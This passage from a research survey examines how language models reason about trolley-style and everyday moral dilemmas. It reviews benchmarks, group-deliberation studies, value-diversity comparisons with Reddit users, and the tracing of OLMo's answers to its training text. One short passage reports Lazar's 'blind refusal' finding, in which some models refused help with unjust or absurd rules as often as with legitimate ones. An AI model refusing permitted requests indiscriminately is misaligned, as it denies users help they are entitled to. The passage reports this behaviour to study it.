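which runs from −1 to +1. Averaged over models, the gap was +0.23 for explanations given after the answer and +0.05 for reasoning that came before it. In percentages, consequentialist reasons made up about 62% of the later explanations and 53% of the earlier reasoning.

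Reasoning before the answer leans further toward deontological principles than the later explanations do. On average, though, it is close to even, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that it tends to favor those principles. Deontological reasons had a clear majority only in dilemmas about gender, where the gap was −0.14.

When models reasoned before answering, they gave fewer consequentialist reasons than when they answered first, but favored saving the larger group more. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they answered first.

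The way the researchers sorted reasons helps to explain this. They classed "egalitarianism", the idea that every life has equal value, as deontological, but models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group. A model that uses the equal value of all lives to justify saving the larger group is counting heads. The researchers classed "save the strong" as consequentialist, though it involves no counting. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether models count heads, and the models' choices are better evidence.

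Samway and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model forced to answer before giving reasons may rely on associations from its training, such as those between kinds of people and their worth, and then justify the answer by its outcomes. If so, the verdict and the reasons would come from different sources, which would matter for the argument about web text.

Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This is sensible, because numbers can't help in choosing between two equal groups. Reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their closest non-reasoning counterparts in all six pairs. Qwen 3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, scored 1.00, the maximum.

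Some of the preference for larger groups also appears to come from post-training. Preference tuning moved the four models tested toward the larger group, for example from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B.

As in the switch case, sparing the larger group doesn't show that a model is utilitarian, because the car will hit one group or the other and the model doesn't have to use anyone as a means or break a promise.

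### Reasoning by a theory on request

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, from everyday dilemmas to decisions that an AI system might have to make on its own. A typical criterion is that a good answer should consider a certain person's interests. A language model checks whether the reasoning meets each criterion, which has a weight from −3 to +3.

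The paper tested 14 reasoning models and graded their thinking traces, the text a model writes before its answer (for closed models, usually a summary of it). On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logical process, such as weighing one consideration against another. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, "I should provide a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks". This resembles the survey of theories in a formulaic essay and does not involve counting heads.

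A companion set, MOREBENCH-THEORY, tells the model which of five theories to apply. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Theory | Central idea | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | act on principles that everyone could follow | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | produce the most happiness overall | 64.8 | 76.0 |
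| Scanlonian contractualism | follow principles nobody could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | do what a person of good character would do | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | follow rules that self-interested people would agree to | 56.7 | 68.8 |

These models did about as well on Kant, utilitarianism's usual textbook opponent, as on Bentham, and only slightly worse on contractualism. A reflexively utilitarian model might be expected to do best on Bentham. The scores also measure what models can do when told to, not how they reason by default.

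*MOREBENCH* describes models as partial to Bentham and Kant and says such leanings "might be side effects of popular training paradigms". It suggests that people's preferences, and their reasons for them, indirectly bring the two theories into training. This is conjecture, because the paper compares finished models and doesn't vary their training. The paper also offers a rival explanation, that the two theories are common in academic writing, which would point to pretraining text. The scores fit both explanations, but they would also fit a third. Each theory has its own scenarios and criteria, and the criteria for Kant and Bentham may simply be easier to meet. The paper's statistical analysis adjusts for differences between models but not for differences in the difficulty of the criteria.

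### Models deliberating in groups

A model's willingness to sacrifice someone also depends on whether it answers alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave final ratings in private.

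In groups, the models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, as more acceptable than they did alone. The odds of a higher rating were an estimated 1.8 times as high in groups (e^β, with β = 0.594 in a regression for ordered ratings). Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

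Groups of people shift in the same direction, and one study traced their shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. To study the shift in models, Keshmirian and colleagues used several questionnaires, including one that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking, impartial concern for everyone and willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. The paper reports that groups scored higher on impartiality when all the models were pooled. But its model-by-model table, as labeled, shows impartiality falling in five of the six models and willingness to harm rising in five. If the table is right, most of the groups became more willing to sacrifice people without becoming more concerned for everyone, a view few utilitarians hold.

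Llama 3.3 groups even became more favorable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. Counting heads cannot explain this shift, but a general loosening of restraint during discussion might, at least for this model.

The copies in a group have the same training as the model alone, so differences in web text can't explain the shift. Training may still determine how a model responds to discussion. But testing a model alone won't show how willing it is to sacrifice someone when it is part of a group.

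### What happens when the numbers change

The classic trolley cases always set five lives against one, so they cannot show how much weight a model gives to each extra life. Two studies provide some evidence on this.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* includes two versions of the switch case, both with five people on the main track. The side track has one person in the first version and four in the second. Every model pulled the lever in both, even when this meant killing four people to save five. Counting heads would produce the same choices, but so did most people in the online game that supplied the scenarios, where 73% pulled the lever in the first version and 68% in the second.

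The paper also lists a case in which the one person is the chooser's mother, which should be a good test of whether anything outweighs the number of lives. But the printed text doesn't fit the case's title, "Mercy", and the vote beside it would mean that 72% of players chose to kill their mothers. It is unclear what scenario the models or the players saw.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the numbers more finely. The models chose whether to sacrifice some people to save others, and the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ran from 1:10 to 10:1. Nothing else about the people varied. When the dilemma was presented as text, most models' probability of acting followed an S-shaped curve as the ratio rose. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1.

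A model that decided strictly by counting lives would never act when acting would kill more people than it saved, and would always act when acting would save more. LLaMA's choices varied with the numbers, but it still did not act 40% of the time when acting would kill one person and save ten. When the same dilemmas were presented as images, models' choices often varied less with the numbers, so a model that seems to count lives in text may hardly do so in images.

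*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 self-driving-car scenarios that vary nine factors at once, including the number of characters, their age, and whether they are crossing legally. It estimates how much changing each factor alone shifts the choice, averaged over the others. A model that only counted heads would show a large effect for number and none for the other eight factors. But an average can hide the most useful information, which is whether a moral fact can ever outweigh the number of lives, and how many more lives it takes before number decides the choice again.

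### A test that would isolate headcounting

A better test would change the numbers and the moral facts separately, then look at how they combine. Suppose a doctor has a small supply of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive. The same supply would instead save n other patients, who each need less. Anyone who goes without dies. The prompt asks what the doctor should do, with n set to 1, 2, 5 or 20, and adds one of these facts or none:

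- *Promise.* Yesterday the doctor promised the drug to the one patient, who turned down a place at another hospital because of it.
- *No consent.* The drug belongs to the one patient, who bought it and refuses to give it up.
- *Special responsibility.* The one patient is ill because of the doctor's own mistake.

None of the facts changes how many people will die. Let S(n, f) be the percentage of answers that give the drug to the n patients when the prompt includes fact f. The effect of the fact is

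E(n, f) = S(n, no added fact) − S(n, f).

For a strict headcounter, E is zero for every fact and every n. The figures below are invented, for two imaginary models that each answer 100 times per cell:

| Added fact | Model A, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 20 | Model B, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 50 | 88 | 97 | 99 |
| Promise | 9 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 12 | 41 | 78 | 96 |
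| No consent | 7 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 31 |
| Special responsibility | 14 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 15 | 47 | 80 | 95 |

Models A and B respond almost identically to the standard dilemma, five against one with no added fact. A saves the five 99% of the time and B 97%. Adding the promise lowers A's rate by 1 point and B's by 19. When the drug belongs to a patient who refuses to give it up, A's rate is 1 point lower than in the standard dilemma and B's is 82 points lower.

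When one life is at stake on each side (the n = 1 column), model A usually keeps the promise. A strict headcounter would keep it only 50% of the time, since the count gives no reason to prefer either side. Model A therefore gives the promise some weight, but none once the numbers differ by even one. Without the n = 1 column, a researcher might conclude that the model had missed the promise altogether.

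Model B shows why the test needs several values of n. At n = 20 the promise changes its answer by only 3 points, so someone who tested only large numbers could mistake it for a headcounter. Its answers at n = 2 and n = 5 show that it weighs the promise against the lives. A model that kept the promise at every n wouldn't be counting heads, but it might be applying a different formula just as mechanically.

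With 100 answers per cell, the margin of error on B's 19-point drop is about 9 points. Collecting more answers to the same story would shrink that margin but wouldn't show whether the drop occurs with other stories. Testing that would require many different stories, preferably less familiar than this one, which resembles Foot's example about a scarce drug. Each story would also need several wordings, given how far GPT-4o's answers moved when only the wording changed.

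The researchers should also add an irrelevant fact of about the same length, such as the patient's hometown. If this fact changed the answers as much as the promise did, the model would be reacting to the presence of an extra sentence rather than to its moral content.

A model could pass the test without being a deontologist, since utilitarians can also have reasons to keep promises. To distinguish utilitarians from headcounters, researchers could use the same design but vary how long each patient would live after treatment.

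*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) already implements part of this design. It makes small additions to the text of a set of base dilemmas without changing the physical consequences. Some additions state the benefit of breaking a rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life". Others add emotional details or change the relationship between the people involved. Combining each addition with different numbers of lives would turn the dilemmas that involve deaths into a version of the test.

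## How varied the moral reasoning of models is

Models disagree about the footbridge dilemma and many other hard cases. They may still reason by formula, because a model can reach different verdicts while weighing the same few considerations each time. The reasons models give are a better guide to how varied their reasoning is than their verdicts are, especially if researchers check whether the reasons change with the case.

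### A narrower range of values than people use

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons models and Reddit users give when responding to moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a personal conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong.

Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so the researchers tried to make the posts hard to recognize. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's jargon, asked it three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each. Ten models, all now well behind the frontier, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Each time, they labeled the behavior acceptable or unacceptable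 and gave a short rationale.

A language model extracted the values each rationale appealed to. It returned 3,783 different expressions, many of them near-duplicates, which clustering software and five annotators reduced to 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appear in both top tens, so the models appealed to much the same common values as people but relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, and care and well-being came next for the models.

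The researchers also measured variety within each dilemma using normalized entropy, which is 0 if every rationale appeals to the same value and 1 if the rationales spread evenly over all the values. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, a smaller difference than the top tens might suggest. One possible reason is that models appeal to the same values in most dilemmas, while people's values change more from one dilemma to the next. That would be a clear sign of a formula, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

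#### Agreement where people disagree

For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who called the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The difference averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a "council" that pooled answers from all the models. The models mostly agreed with people on dilemmas where nearly everyone gave the same verdict. When people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the council, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

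Any adviser with settled views would show this pattern, including a thoughtful person who answered the same question 32 times. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, and a fraction c of people hold that verdict, the difference is 1 − c, which is 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% do.

The same problem affects the comparison of values, since a crowd usually appeals to more values than any one of its members. Pooling models from six families partly addresses this, as does telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender, though the personas didn't improve on the best models. To learn whether a model reasons more narrowly than a person does, researchers would need to compare its rationales with many by the same commenter.

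### Widening the range with a prompt

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' reasons more varied without any further training. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works like this:

1. Count how often people's rationales appeal to each of the 60 values. Call these frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic, fit a mix of values Gₜ that can depart moderately from the overall one. (Formally, Gₜ follows a Dirichlet distribution with parameter αG₀, where α = 10.)
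3. For each answer the model will give, draw a small profile of values from the topic's mix, such as three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma with it.

In the table, the verdict figures without profiling are those of the council.

| Measure | People | Models | Models with profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions in the top ten values | 35.2% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
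| Variety of values within a dilemma (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Average difference from people's verdicts | – | 22 points | 8 points |
| Same, where people disagreed most | – | 31 points | 5 points |

By these figures, profiling closed about two-thirds of the gap in the top-ten share and a little over half of the gap in variety. Part of that improvement came from the models following the prompt, which told them which values to use.

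The improvement in verdicts is more informative, because the prompt didn't contain any verdicts. Some of it may come from varying the prompt, which scatters a model's answers and so makes them look more like those of an evenly split crowd. Scattering can't explain all of it, because the verdicts did not improve when Russo and colleagues built the profiles from the broad categories of moral foundations theory instead. The evidence is still weakened by the fact that the profiles came from the same collection of rationales that the researchers used to judge the result.

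The models could therefore draw on many more values than they did by default. A developer who wants more varied reasons may not need better web text. But the success of profiling doesn't show where the narrow default came from, because a prompt can override a default whatever its source.

### The same moral stage for every dilemma

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the paper that proposed the idea of moral ventriloquism, classifies models' justifications by type, using a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He held that moral reasoning develops through six stages as people mature.

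The paper covers 13 models and six classical dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The others are the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered three kinds of prompt: a direct question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

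| Stage | Typical reason | Models' responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | rights and the social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The results varied little. The average stage ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and from 5.00 to 6.00 across models. The type of prompt made no statistically significant difference.

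The paper overstates the similarity of responses to different dilemmas when it calls them "logically indistinguishable". A stage is a coarse label, and two Stage 5 answers, one about a lifeboat and one about lying to a patient, may share only an appeal to rights. The paper also cites an intraclass correlation above 0.90, but according to its appendix, the calculation treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. It therefore mostly measures whether models that score high on one dilemma also score high on the others. The correlation could be high even if each model gave quite different reasons for each dilemma.

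#### Reasons and choices

The models' reasons were mostly consistent with their choices, which suggests that the moral language may have been more than decoration. The association between the stage of a model's reasoning and its choice of action was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the paper considers typical of Stage 3 or 4, a pattern it calls "moral decoupling".

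But Kohlberg's stages describe the reasoning behind a choice, not the choice itself. Someone at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it. Heinz might refrain because he fears prison or because he respects a universal principle. A mismatch between the stage of a reason and the supposed stage of an action is therefore weak evidence of incoherence.

#### Objections to the scale and the judge

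Psychologists dispute the scale. Carol Gilligan argued that it undervalues care for particular people compared with abstract principle. It's also unclear why a model should resemble the average adult. A moral philosopher would probably reach Stage 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas too, and that wouldn't mean the philosopher was only imitating moral reasoning.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* acknowledges a risk of circularity, because post-training rewards answers that mention rights and universal principles, and such answers also score highest on Kohlberg's scale. As a partial control, the paper cites Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which used fewer moral terms and reportedly had a lower average stage than comparable general models. The claim about stages isn't supported by the paper's own table, where the coding model averaged 5.33, above the similarly sized general-purpose Qwen3-32B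 (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22).

The judges are language models, and they too may mistake principled vocabulary for principled reasoning. Three of them gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they could share a bias. No human annotators checked the stages.

### Consistency and switching between theories

A model with a stock way of reasoning should apply it consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B) with four scenarios they wrote. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked for contradictions between pairs of answers within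 the same ethical theory.

The abstract mentions contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is seven of nine pairs, for the dementia scenario under deontology. Over all four scenarios, the paper's tables imply contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18% overall. (The averages it prints for the last two, 22% and 14%, are higher than its own figures imply.)

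Even 18% is probably too high, because the questions are often worded to favor opposite sides. One describes lying to the mother as violating a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both ask, "Is this morally correct?", but about different acts, so a consistent adviser could answer them differently. The researchers also counted contradictions loosely. In one example, an answer says the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and another says it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers treated the two as inconsistent because they "do not completely align".

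The printed answers are more informative than the rates. Four of the six, all by Llama, end by saying that "ultimately" the matter depends on the circumstances or something similar, a tidy ending typical of formulaic essays.

#### Four steps, five theories

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked at whether models changed moral theory within a single answer. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four set steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among the five theories that *MOREBENCH* uses, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant.

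The dominant theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of moves between steps, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept one theory throughout. If the dominant theory were picked at random at each step, it would change in 80% of moves, so the models showed some persistence. All three models turned to utilitarianism at the third step, though the researchers note that the instruction to consider multiple perspectives may have led them to weigh harms and benefits.

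These switches may not mean much. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory averaged only 24 to 29 at each step. With margins that small, a slight change of wording could change which theory leads.

It's also unclear whether the switches made sense. Huang and colleagues report an average "faithfulness" of about 0.19, which they take to mean that most switches lacked an explicit justification. Answers with no switches automatically score 1 on this measure and account for nearly all of the average, so the scoring model must have rated almost none of the switches faithful. Yet human annotators judged the switches logically justified in 94.4% of their assessments.

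A model can switch between ethical frameworks often and still be reasoning by formula. The invented trolley essay goes from utilitarianism to deontology and back within a few sentences, and would probably count as unstable by this measure. A switch prompted by something in the case would be a better sign of thought.

Mixing theories seemed to improve accuracy. In a separate experiment on 100 scenarios, Huang and colleagues found that six OpenAI models gave the benchmarks' preferred answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any theory, and 53.4% when they had to stick to one. Without the steps, the two scores were nearly equal. The single-theory score is an average over all five theories, so a few that fit the benchmarks poorly could have lowered it. But persuasive arguments changed 88.3% of the answers whose reasoning switched theories at every step, compared with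 68.3% of those whose reasoning never switched.

### The case that frontier models reason well

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that critics overlook how much models have improved. Until about 2022, the idea of an AI system with any moral competence was fanciful. Lazar thinks current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

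Lazar's lab tested how well models notice what matters morally in a case. It generated 1,000 cases, asked models to list the morally relevant features, and then added distractions such as irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat transcript. The models still picked out largely the same features. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although the distractions badly confused a very small model.

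*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) also reexamines *MOREBENCH*, which had human experts write grading criteria and models write open-ended analyses. Zhu and Lazar had models write the criteria too. On 100 cases, criteria written by three frontier models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the human criteria covered. The same models' open-ended answers had scored only 68.2% to 71.9%. Like the profiling results, this suggests that models know of considerations they leave out by default.

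The test doesn't distinguish well between strong and weak models, however. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test also doesn't penalize extra criteria, so a long generic list can score well.

The items that only one side included are more informative. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the humans had:

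| Subject of the criterion | Only in human lists | Only in model lists |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting reasoning to the conclusion | 102 | 816 |
| Balanced framing of the dilemma | 103 | 597 |
| Effects on institutions or the public | 198 | 135 |
| Effects on careers, money or reputation | 152 | 85 |
| All consequences, harms and benefits | 917 | 878 |

The models added far more about how to present an argument, and the humans added somewhat more about what would happen to the people and institutions involved. Such consequences made up about 15% of the models' additions and 36% of the humans'. Good reasoning needs both kinds of material, but balance and a neat link to the conclusion are also features of formulaic essays.

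Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human-written criteria were too specific and broke *MOREBENCH*'s own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria, 44% of the total, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The rewrite is a fair correction if the original criteria demanded one particular line of argument, but it also makes the criteria easier for a generic answer to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2.

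Lazar is less impressed by the coherence of models' judgments. Another experiment used series of seven statements, each clearly preferable to the one before. A coherent model should choose the later statements more often when it compares each with the same unrelated alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%.

In a study of what Lazar calls "blind refusal", users asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two cases. Such indiscriminate refusal is highly formulaic moral reasoning, and Lazar attributes it to post-training.

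### What uniform reasoning shows about its cause

By itself, uniform reasoning shows nothing about where it came from. An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Let U be the finding that a model gives much the same reasons in every case. What matters is the ratio

P(U | the model learned from formulaic essays) / P(U | the model did not).

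If models would probably reason uniformly anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from U. Post-training could produce this uniformity by rewarding a single voice. The prompt could also elicit a stock answer, as when Russo and colleagues asked an "impartial moral evaluator" for a "concise explanation". Or a model might apply sound principles consistently, which would look uniform on a coarse measure such as Kohlberg's stages.

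None of these studies varied the text a model learned from. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* attributes its results to alignment training, but all 13 of its models had gone through post-training, so the study included no base versions for comparison. The paper calls its inference correlational.

The Reddit comparison complicates the explanation from web text. Models train extensively on Reddit, including the forum that supplied the dilemmas, so their training data already contains the varied reasons people give there. If formulaic essays are responsible for the narrow default, something must have led the models to follow the essays rather than the forum.

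## Tracing moral answers back to training text

If a model takes its moral reasoning from formulaic essays rather than forum threads, its answers may contain traces of those essays. Finding them requires the training data, which most developers keep secret. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used in every stage of training its OLMo models, so researchers can search it for the phrases and sentence patterns in a model's answers.

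### Sentence patterns

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs across many texts. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The example comes from *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to trace a model's style to its training data.

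"Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text" checks whether the templates used by an early OLMo model were among the 50,000 most common sequences of six part-of-speech tags in a sample of its pretraining data. About 75% were, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, OLMo already predicted the templates better than other sequences, so fine-tuning did not create them.

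The gap between 75% and 34% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a template is by definition a sequence that OLMo used often, and sequences that are common in one body of English tend to be common in others. A fairer comparison would have used sequences that recur in human writing on the same subjects. The paper's abstract describes the 34% as a figure for human-authored text, but the reported experiment used the random sequences.

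The gap between models and people in how often they use templates also depends on genre. In summaries of movie reviews, at least 89% of each model's texts contained a template of six parts, compared with 46% of the human-written ones. In medical evidence reviews, which follow a set form whoever writes them, the figures were 88% on average for models and 83% for people. Student essays on ethics might resemble the medical reviews, but nobody has measured them this way.

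In a follow-up, *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether sentence patterns can affect what a model answers as well as how it writes. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 21,606 short statements about pairs such as Paris and France, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. Afterward, the largest of three models completed 94% of the pairs correctly when the statement used its own subject's pattern, but only 40% when it used another subject's. Replacing key words with their antonyms changed the meaning but barely affected accuracy (93%). Replacing them with random words reduced accuracy to 13%, so the model needed more than the pattern to answer correctly.

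A model trained on many essays with the same structure might likewise learn to associate that structure with a verdict. A question phrased like an essay assignment could elicit the answer those essays usually give. This is only an analogy, since the experiment used factual statements and tied each subject to a single pattern far more tightly than web text does.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

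*One Model, Many Morals* goes further in connecting moral answers with training text. The researchers asked 13 open-weight models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated questions from three benchmarks, two originally in English and one in Chinese. The fourth, UNIMORAL, needed no translation because speakers of each language had supplied its dilemmas and verdicts.

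The models' verdicts varied with the language. On UNIMORAL, they matched native speakers best in English, with a weighted F1 score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The values that predicted the verdicts also varied. On the translated questions, wording about care for others made the models more likely to answer "permissible" in four of the six languages. On UNIMORAL, how much importance the human judges gave to care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language.

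The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. The researchers took explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, and had Llama 3.3 70B rate how much each drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in every language except Hindi, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology led with 0.38. The explanations also followed similar steps in all six languages, most often identifying the problem and applying an ethical framework.

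#### How much of this is a default?

Several of the prompts named the theory to apply, as in *Where Paths Split*, which weakens the apparent evidence here for a utilitarian default. The ETHICS benchmark has separate sections on utilitarianism, deontology, virtue, justice and common sense, and the Hindi prompt for the utilitarianism section describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The overall shares therefore depend partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmarks contain. The commonsense section alone would be a better guide to the models' default, because its prompt names no theory.

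The utilitarian label is also broad. Llama's instructions defined utilitarianism as a focus on consequences, so an explanation could score highly for weighing the harm to one person, without considering how many people each option affected. The 0.56 share is therefore weak evidence of how often the model decided by comparing those numbers.

The Hindi exception may not reflect a duty-based outlook. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi on the deontology section, and 0.94 in English and 0.45 in Hindi on the utilitarianism section. Guessing would have scored much higher than 0.13, so the model may have misread the Hindi prompts, or the researchers' software may have failed to parse its answers. If the Hindi explanations were faulty too, their mix of frameworks is weak evidence of the model's ethical outlook.

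One expert checked Llama's ratings on 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi. The average error was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings in the other four languages had no such check.

### How OLMoTrace works

The researchers switched to OLMo-2-32B, whose training data they could search, to look for the source of moral reasoning. They did not trace the Qwen explanations, which they had found to be mostly utilitarian, so the two sets of results describe different models.

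The search tool, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced, finds verbatim matches between a model's answer and its training data. For OLMo-2-32B, that means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average, because an index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It works in five steps:

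1. Find every run of words in the answer that also occurs somewhere in the training data, and keep only the longest version of each. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs, meaning those that are long or contain rare words. To rank them, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the training data, and a lower product means a more distinctive run. From an answer of L tokens, it keeps 0.05 × L runs, rounded up.
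3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each run. If there are more than ten, choose ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole prompt and answer, using a standard search formula called BM25.

If the phrase "the greatest good for the greatest number" appears in an answer and in thousands of training documents, the tool would show ten of those documents, chosen at random. The model could have learned the phrase from any of the others, or from all of them together. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, and *One Model, Many Morals* repeats the warning in its ethics statement.

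### Where the matches came from

The researchers traced 26,382 English answers and smaller sets in the other five languages. For English, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining. Nearly all of the training data is pretraining data, however, so this high share may not show that web text shapes moral answers. The table compares each stage's share of the retrieved documents with its share of the training tokens, calculated from Liu and colleagues' totals for the same model.

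| Training stage | Share of training tokens | Share of documents retrieved for English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Post-training data turns up about 80 times as often as its size would predict. This may mostly reflect a similarity in form, since the prompts asked for step-by-step answers like those in post-training data. Even so, pretraining's 96.4% share of the results does not show that it matters more than post-training, because picking training documents at random would give it an even higher share.

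DCLM, the filtered web crawl, supplied more than 90% of the documents for English answers, but only about 51% for Chinese answers and 18% for Russian ones.

#### Debate pages and essay services

The matches were spread over a wide variety of websites, including blogs, debate forums, educational pages and counseling sites. These pages were among the most frequent for English answers:

- a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management (10,923 matches)
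- an online debate about whether utilitarianism is better than its rivals (10,278)
- a pastor's blog post on whether abortion is comparable to the Holocaust (8,159)
- a post on the forum LessWrong about consequentialism (4,729)

The debate page is the kind of text people worry about. But OLMo had to apply utilitarianism to answer some of the questions, and such an answer will naturally share phrases with a debate about it. The counts also include some repetition. The pastor's monthly archive has exactly as many matches as the post, presumably because it contains the same text.

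The Chinese results include the most direct link to student essays. Four of the ten most frequent sources for Chinese answers were pages from essay-writing services, and the top one had 1,098 matches. OLMo's training data contains such pages, and its moral answers share wording with them. Only one of the four has a clearly moral topic, attitudes to animal experiments. The others concern executives' self-interest, job satisfaction and modernist architecture. An essay on architecture is unlikely to have supplied a moral verdict, so these matches probably reflect the general phrasing of essays, which fits the idea that models learn style from such text more than positions.

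#### Theory terms

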